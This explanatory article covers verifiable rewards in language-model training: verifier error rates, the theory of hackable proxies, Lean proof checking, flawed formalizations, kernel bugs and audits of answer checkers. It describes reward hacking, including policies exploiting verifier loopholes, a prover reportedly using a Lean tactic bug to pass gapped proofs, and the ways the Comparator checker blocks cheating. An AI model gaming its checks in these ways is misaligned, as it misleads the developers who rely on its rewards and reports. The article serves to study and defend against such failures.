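# Which tasks have a faithful verifiable reward, and how developers can tell before training on it

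## What it means for a reward to be verifiable and faithful

To train a language model with reinforcement learning, a developer starts with a model that can already write fluent text, samples answers from it, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program produces the scores by comparing a final answer with an answer key, running code against a set of tests, or passing a proof to a proof checker. These scores cost little and need no human rater, but the model learns to produce whatever the program accepts, which may include answers the developer never wanted.

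RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual form of RLHF. People compare two responses to the same prompt, the developer trains a second neural network (a reward model) to predict which response people would prefer, and the language model then trains against those predictions. The reward model is an estimate built from noisy judgments, and a language model that trains against it for long enough can exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. RLVR replaces the reward model with a check, and how much this reduces the risk of exploitation depends on the check.

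### How the training works

The model in training goes by the name of the policy, and whatever turns its outputs into rewards is the verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), into four steps. The developer gives the policy a prompt, say a competition problem, and samples a group of outputs. The verifier assigns each output a reward *r*, either 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of its group and computes an "advantage":

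$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Finally, the update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the verifier accepts 4 of 16 outputs. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all 16, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from the starting model.

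This calculation uses only the verifier's verdict, so a wrong output that the verifier accepts earns the same +1.73 as a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO therefore amplifies accepted mistakes along with accepted successes.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in their paper on *Tülu 3*, a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used about 30,000 prompts. Half were math problems, and a program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the answer key. The other half were instructions with a constraint, such as a minimum length, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. The gains were modest, with the smallest model improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

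Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with rule-based rewards alone, using 16 sampled outputs per question and 10,400 training steps. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose rules over learned reward models for this stage because it had seen policies exploit them during long training runs.

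RLVR spread quickly. At the end of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, it now underpins most open reasoning models. Lambert and Timbers (2026) found in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that recipes have since become more elaborate. For DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers trained ten or more specialist models, each with reinforcement learning in its own domain, then distilled them into a single model. The domains include agentic work, where the model takes many steps with tools and a correct answer is harder to define than in a competition problem.

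### Verifiable and faithful

A reward is *verifiable* when a program can return a verdict on an output. It is *faithful* when it still tracks success at the intended task after a model has been optimised against it. Verifiability depends only on the program, while faithfulness also depends on what the developer wants, the policy, and how strongly training optimises that policy.

Tülu 3's constrained instructions show that a reward can be verifiable without being faithful. A function can check perfectly whether a response satisfies a length constraint, but it checks only that, and the person who wrote the instruction also wanted a good response. Lambert and colleagues reported that some of the runs that drifted furthest from the starting model produced what they called overoptimized outputs on these prompts, though the checking functions may have worked exactly as written. They also found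 that larger drift usually came with lower average scores across their full set of evaluations.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier review that presents RLVR as effectively ending reward hacking (earning high reward without doing the intended task), on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They reply that a verifier is a program with failure modes of its own. Both sides can be right about the compiler. It is very hard to make a compiler accept code that does not compile, and almost nobody's intended task is "write code that compiles". The dispute turns on the distance between what the checker tests and what the developer wants, and that distance varies from task to task. Three questions locate it:

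1. **Does the written specification say what is wanted?** For a mathematics problem the specification is usually "the final answer equals the key". If the developer also wants sound reasoning, then a correct answer reached through flawed steps meets the specification and fails the task. No improvement to the answer-matching program will fix that.
2. **Does the verifier implement the specification?** A program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the key reads "1/2". The specification was fine and the code was not.
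3. **Can the policy reach the gaps?** A loophole affects training only if the policy sometimes stumbles into it, because the update can strengthen only what sampling turns up.

Developers can easily neglect the third question because they can study a specification and its code without looking at a model. In the simplest case, which Rad and colleagues analyze, a type of output with zero probability at the start of training stays at zero. This limit applies to both good solutions and cheats. It gives less protection against cheats than it might seem to, because a more capable policy explores more, and a policy that works on a computer may be able to alter the tests themselves. The answer may therefore change from "no" to "yes" when a developer trains a different model.

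### Error rates and what they hide

A verifier can err in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong output that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate. A single number, which Rad and colleagues credit to the statistician W. J. Youden (1950), combines them:

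$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

A perfect verifier has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. Below 0, it accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

A verifier with a high *J* can still give a large share of its rewards to wrong outputs. Suppose a policy solves 10% of its problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.85. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. The other 900 are wrong and it accepts 45. Wrong outputs therefore receive 45 of the 135 rewards, or one third. When correct outputs are scarce, a small error rate applies to a large pool of wrong ones, which is also why a good medical test can mislead when a disease is rare. With the same verifier, the share of rewards that goes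 to wrong outputs changes steeply with the policy's success rate.

| Problems the policy solves | Outputs rightly rewarded | Outputs wrongly rewarded | Share of rewards going to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 85% |
| 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.5% | under 1% |

So rewards are least reliable on the hardest problems, which tend to be the ones a developer most wants the model to learn.

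If the errors are random, a policy in the 10% row won't necessarily learn to be wrong. Over a large group of outputs in the example, the mean reward is 0.135 and the standard deviation is about 0.34. A correct output then has an average advantage of +2.24. A wrong output averages −0.25, because nineteen wrong outputs receive a small penalty for every one that passes. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the two averages always equals *J* divided by the standard deviation. In their model, if *J* is positive, errors slow learning down without changing where it ends up. As the policy improves, it also moves down the table, and a larger share of its rewards goes to correct outputs.

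That result assumes that whether the verifier errs depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. Suppose instead that the 45 wrong outputs the verifier accepted all share a feature, perhaps a particular phrase at the end, and that the verifier accepts anything with that phrase. The false positive rate is still 5% and *J* is still 0.85. But an output with the phrase now passes every time, while a correct solution without it passes nine times in ten. Outputs with the phrase get an advantage of +2.53, compared with +2.24 for solving the problem, and the phrase is probably easier to produce, so training will favour it. Once half of the policy's wrong outputs contain the phrase, the false positive rate is at least 50%, and the *J* that the developer measured before training no longer applies.

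Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when it depends on a property of the output that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude from their survey that exploitability affects the outcome of training more than the error rate does. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted an error and from ordinary verifiers, such as language models used as graders, whose weaknesses the policy came to exploit during training. This evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Their conclusion implies that a developer with a new verifier should check what its errors have in common as well as how often they occur.

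### When a proxy is hackable

The theory of reward hacking offers a stricter test. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from two reward functions, the proxy that training uses and the true reward that expresses what the developer wants. Write *P*(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and *T*(π) for its average true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

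$$P(\pi') > P(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad T(\pi') < T(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The proxy may score two plans equally when their true values differ, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when by intuition.

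The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to outputs, and training can shift those probabilities by any amount. For policies of this kind, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically, setting aside rewards that are the same for every policy. Accepting one wrong output on one solvable problem is enough for a verifier to fail this condition. On that problem, a policy that answers correctly half the time and otherwise writes rejected nonsense earns a proxy reward of at most 0.5. A policy that writes the accepted wrong output 60% of the time and rejected nonsense otherwise earns 0.6 and never solves the problem.

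Practically every real verifier is hackable by this definition, so the label cannot help a developer choose between two of them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, since training may never pass through the bad policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a looser definition based on a comparison with some base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. This is closer to what a developer worries about, which is that training will leave the model worse than before. But it misses a case that matters in RLVR, where the reward climbs for weeks and real performance stays flat. To rule out that case too, a faithful reward should keep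 tracking success over the amount of training the developer intends to do.

### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of the optimistic view of verifiable tasks. Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to verify. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance can make checking easier still. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that takes a minute to propose takes years to evaluate. From this Wei derives a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

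Wei breaks verifiability into five criteria. Only two of them have much to do with faithfulness.

| Criterion | What Wei means by it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Faithfulness: without agreement there is no settled task for the specification to describe |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Convenience |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Convenience |
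| Low noise | The verdict correlates as tightly as possible with quality | Faithfulness, on the outputs where someone measured the correlation |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions by degree of quality | Convenience: finer scores give the policy more to learn from |

Speed and scale determine whether training is practical. A year-long clinical trial could be an excellent measure of a diet but would be too slow to use as a training reward. A developer who needs a fast check may replace a slow measurement with a fast but less faithful proxy. Wei treats the fifth criterion as dispensable because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous score.

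Of the five criteria, low noise is the closest to what a developer needs, but it isn't enough. As the phrase example showed, a correlation measured on today's outputs is weak evidence about the outputs that training will produce. None of the five criteria covers whether the policy can reach the verifier's gaps. Wei's premise is that deep learning can optimise virtually anything people can measure, which is a good reason to expect both high scores on verifiable tasks and trouble wherever the measure doesn't match the task.

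One of Wei's own examples shows how a reward can be verifiable without being faithful. He writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can check that pages load and photographs appear, but not that the site never leaks passwords, because that depends on every possible input and a visitor tries only a few. It is often easy to confirm a reported bug, but much harder to establish that there are none. A reward for "works for the visitor" is verifiable in Wei's sense, yet a policy could earn it with a site that leaks passwords.

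### Training on a reward and releasing the model

A developer with a candidate verifier must first decide whether to train on its reward at all. This means predicting how the reward will behave once the policy is optimized against it, using the verifier's errors on the current policy's outputs and deliberate attempts to fool it. A reward that would fail over a long run can still be good enough for a short one. DeepSeek's final stage of training for R1 mixed rule-based rewards with a learned model of human preferences, but used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the company had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

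The later decision is whether to release the trained model. The training reward is almost worthless as evidence for this decision, because training selected the model for its ability to earn that reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating reward learning as a way to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it. A model trained on a flawed reward may still be fit to release because it never exploited the flaw, while training on an excellent reward for competition mathematics may make a model worse at something the reward didn't measure. Lambert and colleagues saw a mild form of the second problem. Some of their small-model runs reached 89.4% on the grade-school benchmark, above the 87.6% of the version they released, but tended to do worse on other measures. They chose their final models from intermediate checkpoints by scores on a development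 set of benchmarks, and kept a further set that they did not look at until the end.

Testing on fresh problems guards against a model that has memorised its training set, but is less effective against one that has learned to fool its verifier. For the MATH benchmark, Lambert and colleagues used the same answer-matching rules for the training reward and the evaluation, so exploiting any quirk in those rules would have raised both scores. Before deciding whether to release a model, developers need to audit a sample of accepted outputs using better evidence of correctness than the verifier gives, such as an expert's reading or a much larger set of tests. The audit can still miss errors in outputs outside the sample.

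## Theorem proving checked by Lean

A proof checker comes closer than any other verifier used in RLVR to making such an audit unnecessary. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A developer who trains a model to write Lean proofs gets a pass or a fail on each one without an answer key or a human grader. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that its AI had found, each with a proof that Lean accepts. SiliconANGLE (2026) observed that these proofs remove the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. Most of what can go wrong with Lean as a reward comes from mismatches of this kind, and a smaller part comes from bugs in the checking software.

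### What the kernel certifies

Lean's guarantee depends on one small component called the kernel. People and models usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "search the library for a lemma that fits". Tactics can be complicated and can have bugs, but this normally does no harm because a tactic has to produce a fully explicit proof, which the kernel checks against a fixed set of logical rules.

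Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace the path from a mathematical question to a reported result in five steps:

1. Someone poses a problem in ordinary mathematical language.
2. A person or a model translates it into a Lean statement. This translation is the formalization.
3. The model under test or in training writes a proof of the Lean statement.
4. The kernel checks the proof and returns a pass or a fail.
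5. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the verdicts into a benchmark score or a reward.

The kernel operates only at step 4, where it checks whether the proof proves the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement matches the original problem, whether the original problem made sense, or whether the verdict the harness recorded came from the kernel.

How faithful the reward is therefore depends on which task the developer intends. If the task is to prove whatever Lean statement the model receives, only a software bug can make the reward wrong. If it is to solve mathematical problems as mathematicians understand them, any mistake in translating a problem into Lean also makes the reward wrong.

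### Formal statements that miss their problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five widely used Lean benchmarks, including forks and corrected releases, for a total of 13 versions and about 10,000 entries. They mainly used static checkers, programs that scan a Lean statement for known traps. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a mechanical certificate of an error, such as specific numbers for which the claimed theorem is false.

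Neither number is an error rate. Most findings are warnings that a trap might be present, and when the researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand, 42 were real. Several of the 13 versions are copies of one another, so the same bad statement can count more than once. Half of the certified issues are the 199 in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, where a file declares an axiom or leaves a gap in a proof. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could get its proof accepted by citing an axiom that contains the answer.

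Outside ProverBench, the checkers certified about two issues per hundred entries. Static checkers can miss many errors because they analyze only the Lean code and cannot compare it with the problem it came from. They certified 5 issues in the original version of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate textbook problems, but a separate audit marked 204 of 367 statements from the original release as incorrect. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) used the labels from that audit.

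Readers can understand some of the defects without knowing Lean. One problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad is to prove that, given 997 points in a plane, the line segments joining every pair have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early formalization in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, left out the hypothesis that the 997 points are all different, which a human reader assumes without noticing. Without that hypothesis the claim is false, because the points could all lie in the same place, leaving only one midpoint.

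Arithmetic on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) sets a different trap. Lean requires the difference of two natural numbers to be a natural number, and it has no negative ones to offer, so it evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. Take a problem that defines

$$P = t^2 - 12t + 180$$

for days *t* from 1 to 6 and asks on which day *P* equals 160. In ordinary arithmetic, day 2 gives 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean, 4 − 24 is 0, so *P* is 180. In fact *t*² is less than 12*t* on all six days, so *P* never changes, and the formal theorem "*P* is 160 exactly when *t* is 2" is false. Division causes similar trouble, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero.

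Another CombiBench problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word that repeats with a shortest period *N*. To express "shortest", the formalization required that no number below *N* be a period of the word. But zero is below *N*, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so by Lean's definition every word has period zero. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model can prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics, and Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof. A theorem whose hypotheses nothing can satisfy is called *vacuous*.

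A false statement has no proof, so every sampled attempt fails, the policy learns nothing from that problem, and the developer wastes some computing time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues saw a similar effect on benchmark scores. They tested two models on 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable, and neither model solved any. After they repaired the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

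A vacuous statement is worse, because a model can earn the full reward by finding the contradiction in its hypotheses. This error is exploitable, since looking for contradictory hypotheses would also work on every other vacuous statement in the training set. How strongly training would favour this technique depends on how many such statements the set contains. The audit covered benchmarks, and the larger collections that developers train on could be better or worse, though they probably get less human review per statement.

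### Erdős problem 124

Sometimes the problem itself is flawed before anyone formalizes it in Lean. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 in Lean on its own. In a thread on the Lean forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within an hour that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited.

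Bloom answered the same day. The proof was correct, and it settled a question that Erdős had asked in at least one place. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. As far as Bloom could tell, the solution gave no information about the harder version, which came from the original paper.

The problem concerns a set of whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once. For example, 20 = 9 + 4 + 7. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in a library of formalized conjectures, now gives the two versions of the problem separately. The easier version allows exponent zero, so the number 1 is available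 once for each base, while the harder version starts at a higher exponent.

Having those extra 1s makes the problem short. List all the available powers in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. A known result called Brown's criterion applies to any such list that starts with 1. If no entry exceeds the total of the earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of entries, each used at most once. Let *a* be the next entry. For each base *d*, let *d*^*m* be its smallest power not yet on the list, which must be at least *a*. The powers of *d* already on the list add up to

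$$1 + d + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m - 1}{d - 1} \ge \frac{a - 1}{d - 1}$$

Adding this up over all the bases and using the condition on the fractions shows that the earlier entries total at least *a* − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list starts at 3 or higher, so the argument fails at its first step.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote, in a comment reposted on Hacker News, that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem is a consequence of Brown's criterion, but nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question in the later papers, though he called this speculation.

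Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the episode as a misformalization. Bloom places the error earlier, since the Lean statement followed a text that Erdős had published. A developer who checked the formalization against that text would have found nothing wrong, and only someone who knew the original paper could have pointed out the harder question. A reward based on the Lean statement would have given full credit for an answer to the easier one.

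Mathematicians who use these tools have become careful about who writes the statement. For Erdős problem 367, Aristotle completed the formal proof, but Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to Tao's account in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

### Searching for vacuous statements

A developer can look for vacuous statements automatically. Mei and Douglas describe a *vacuity check* that runs once a proof exists. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries to compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. This check would catch the few-line proof about periodic words, which works for any conclusion.

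The idea came from an error in their own project, which translates a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists a function's zeros in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by increasing real part. No complete list can have that order, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none comes first. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory. Only the vacuity check flagged the statement. The proof compiled, and all the model-based methods in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, accepted the statement as a faithful translation.

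Mei and Douglas combined the placeholder test with two other checks. A program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, and language models compare the Lean statement with its source. On 471 statements from their own project, 4.8% of those that passed all the checks were wrong, compared with 15.7% of those that passed when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. The combined method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. This test set includes past errors from the project in which the researchers developed the method, so these results probably overstate how well it works. On ProofNet, which has no proofs for the placeholder test to run on, 9.2% of the statements that passed the other checks were wrong by the dataset's labels, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5 alone.

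Sampling values also exposed mistakes in the sources. In a set of graduate-level problems, it led expert reviewers to 37 statements that the dataset labelled correct but that had flawed original wording. One claimed a bound on a power series that fails for the exponential function. The Lean translation accurately reproduced this false claim, so the language models that judged the translation faithful were correct.

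Research mathematics is harder to check because it often needs definitions that Lean's standard library doesn't contain. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved part of a conjecture that classifies certain curved spaces, and supported the paper with about 240,000 lines of Lean. The formal theorem assumes up to 17 published results and uses around 500 new definitions. The mathematicians say the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out is vacuity, where the definitions describe no space at all or one of the assumed results is false as written.

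To test for this, they had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible, or to refute one of the assumptions. The code still assumed 48 published results at the time. The model didn't prove the stronger theorem, but it found two faulty assumptions. One accurately copied a published statement that was wrong, and the other did not match its source. The mathematicians fixed both. Formally constructing one of the known spaces would show that the definitions are not empty, but they have not yet done so.

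### Proofs that should have failed

The kernel worked correctly in the cases so far, but the checking software can also fail, and a trained model can benefit. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful lemma, could leave a gap in a proof without reporting an error. Lean normally warns about gaps when it adds the finished theorem to its records. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before that step, so no warning appeared and the kernel never checked the theorem. A harness that accepted any proof without errors or warnings counted it as valid.

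Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs can't support a claim that broad, since the model might have produced them by chance, without training having reinforced the use of the bug. But the two proofs printed in full both combine `apply?` with the same detour through infinite cardinal numbers, as one would expect if training had rewarded the trick.

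A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted it.

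Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the bug in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When the kernel processed certain complicated data types, it dropped parts of the definition that nothing else used, and it never checked them. An invalid expression hidden in those parts could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof and from which any theorem follows. Lean's usual front end would have caught the expression, so the proof used a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel.

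Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs by hiding from the kernel an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been public, and fixed, for about a week. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it to Lean's developers, who pushed a fix an hour later.

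Independent checkers are still the best defence against this kind of failure. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) listed several and argued that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch. The Collatz proof got through only because two programs had different bugs. But checkers can be less independent than they look. Lean4lean, another checker on that list, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design.

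Models can evidently help to find holes in a kernel. Six days before the fix, Lean's developers had patched another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Lean (2026) release note. If a policy found such a bug during training, the same trick would earn it a reward on every problem, however low the measured error rate had been until then. Developers can reduce this risk by forbidding submitted proofs from running their own programs inside Lean, which was the only way to reach the Collatz bug, and by keeping a second checker up to date.

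### How FrontierMath Erdős guards its checks

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that combines many of these precautions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none.

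The benchmark accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator, a checker that Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Comparator receives a trusted copy of the statement from the benchmark and an untrusted proof from the model.

| What a submission might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Alter the model's own copy of Lean, its library or the statement | Only the text of the proof leaves the model's workspace |
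| Run code during compilation to change the verdict | Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox and computes the verdict outside it |
| Prove an easier theorem that looks similar | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefine a term that the statement uses | Every definition behind the statement must be identical too |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a gap | Comparator permits only Lean's three standard axioms |
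| Avoid the kernel | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

Developers still have to trust Comparator itself, its sandbox and the kernel. The Collatz bug also got past Comparator, according to a Lean (2026) release note. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checks this strict for training rewards as well as benchmarks.

None of these protections helps if the trusted statement is wrong, because Comparator would then certify a proof of the wrong theorem. Existing formalizations covered 50 of the 68 conjectures, and where a problem had several, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An automatic pipeline formalized the other 18, and Bloom read each formalization to confirm that it matched the original problem.

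The interpretation of a single word can decide whether a statement is true. In an earlier AI search through 353 formalized Erdős statements, one problem used the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. The AI disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. A kernel can't check which meaning Erdős intended.

Models are also allowed to prove a conjecture's negation, so the results provide a rough check on whether the conjectures are stated correctly. A strong model would probably have quickly settled any conjecture that had contradictory hypotheses or failed for a trivial reason such as division by zero. Across all its attempts, including some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five conjectures, and the cheapest solution cost $47. The other 63 may still contain subtle errors, but obvious ones seem unlikely.

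Formal proofs also remove the need to write a separate checking program for each task, as other benchmarks of open questions require. Epoch AI withdrew two problems from one such benchmark in July 2026 because their checkers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Lean has its own false negatives. A model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, often because the standard library lacks a result the argument relies on. The model then has to prove that result from scratch or receive no reward. Training on this reward would favor arguments that are easy to formalize, which may not be the ones mathematicians find most useful.

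### Verified software

Lean can also check proofs about programs. A developer writes down a property that a program should have, and a person or a model proves that it holds for every possible input. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a set of tests, which covers only the inputs someone thought to try. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of this kind for open-source software, covering properties such as the absence of memory errors. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, reports that ten AI agents also built and proved lean-zip, an implementation of the compression library zlib.

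The proofs establish the properties that someone wrote down, and users usually want more. For example, a program that exits immediately has no memory errors. Suppose a developer rewarded a policy for writing a compression library and proving a natural property, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The policy could write a library that leaves every file unchanged, and the proof would be valid and very short. The developer could then require the output to be smaller than the input, but no lossless method can shrink every file, so a sensible requirement would have to specify which files should shrink and by how much, and it would still not cover speed.

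Engineers who verify software faced this problem long before it arose with language models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial projects in which specification errors made up a substantial share of the defects found during proof attempts. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal specification extensively before it described the behaviour they intended.

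## Mathematics problems marked by their final answer

The developers of Tülu 3 and R1-Zero trained them on mathematics without Lean. They compared each model's final answer with an answer key, which requires no formalization and works for any problem with a short answer, such as a number or a formula. A program that makes this comparison never examines the working, and it can be surprisingly bad at recognising the answer.

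### How an answer checker works

Suppose the key reads "1/2" and the model's solution ends with "so the probability is 0.5." A typical checker works in three steps.

1. **Extraction.** The program finds the final answer in the text. Developers usually tell the model to put its answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. If the model forgets, the program may fall back on a cruder search. One that looked for the last number in "the probability is 1/2" would return 2.
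2. **Normalisation.** The program removes spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop and anything else that should not affect the meaning.
3. **Comparison.** A string rule compares characters, so it rejects "0.5". A numerical rule converts both answers to numbers and accepts. It needs some tolerance, because a model that writes 0.33333 for 1/3 should pass. A symbolic rule uses computer algebra to test whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, which shows that 1/√2 equals √2/2.

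Some pairs of answers match only in context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an angle, where the key was π/4 and a checker rejected 45°. In other cases the question is unclear. A strict marker could reasonably reject 0.5 if the question asked for a fraction in lowest terms.

### An audit of four checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often checkers reject answers known to be correct. The audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or converting a fraction to a decimal. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to judge it by hand.

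| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic rule | 87.3% | Crashes; it accepted every rewrite it could process |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

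The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Two developers who both report using Math-Verify may therefore be training on quite different rewards. Most of the failures also have trivial causes. For example, the default setting accepts some expressions but rejects the same expressions when they are followed by a full stop.

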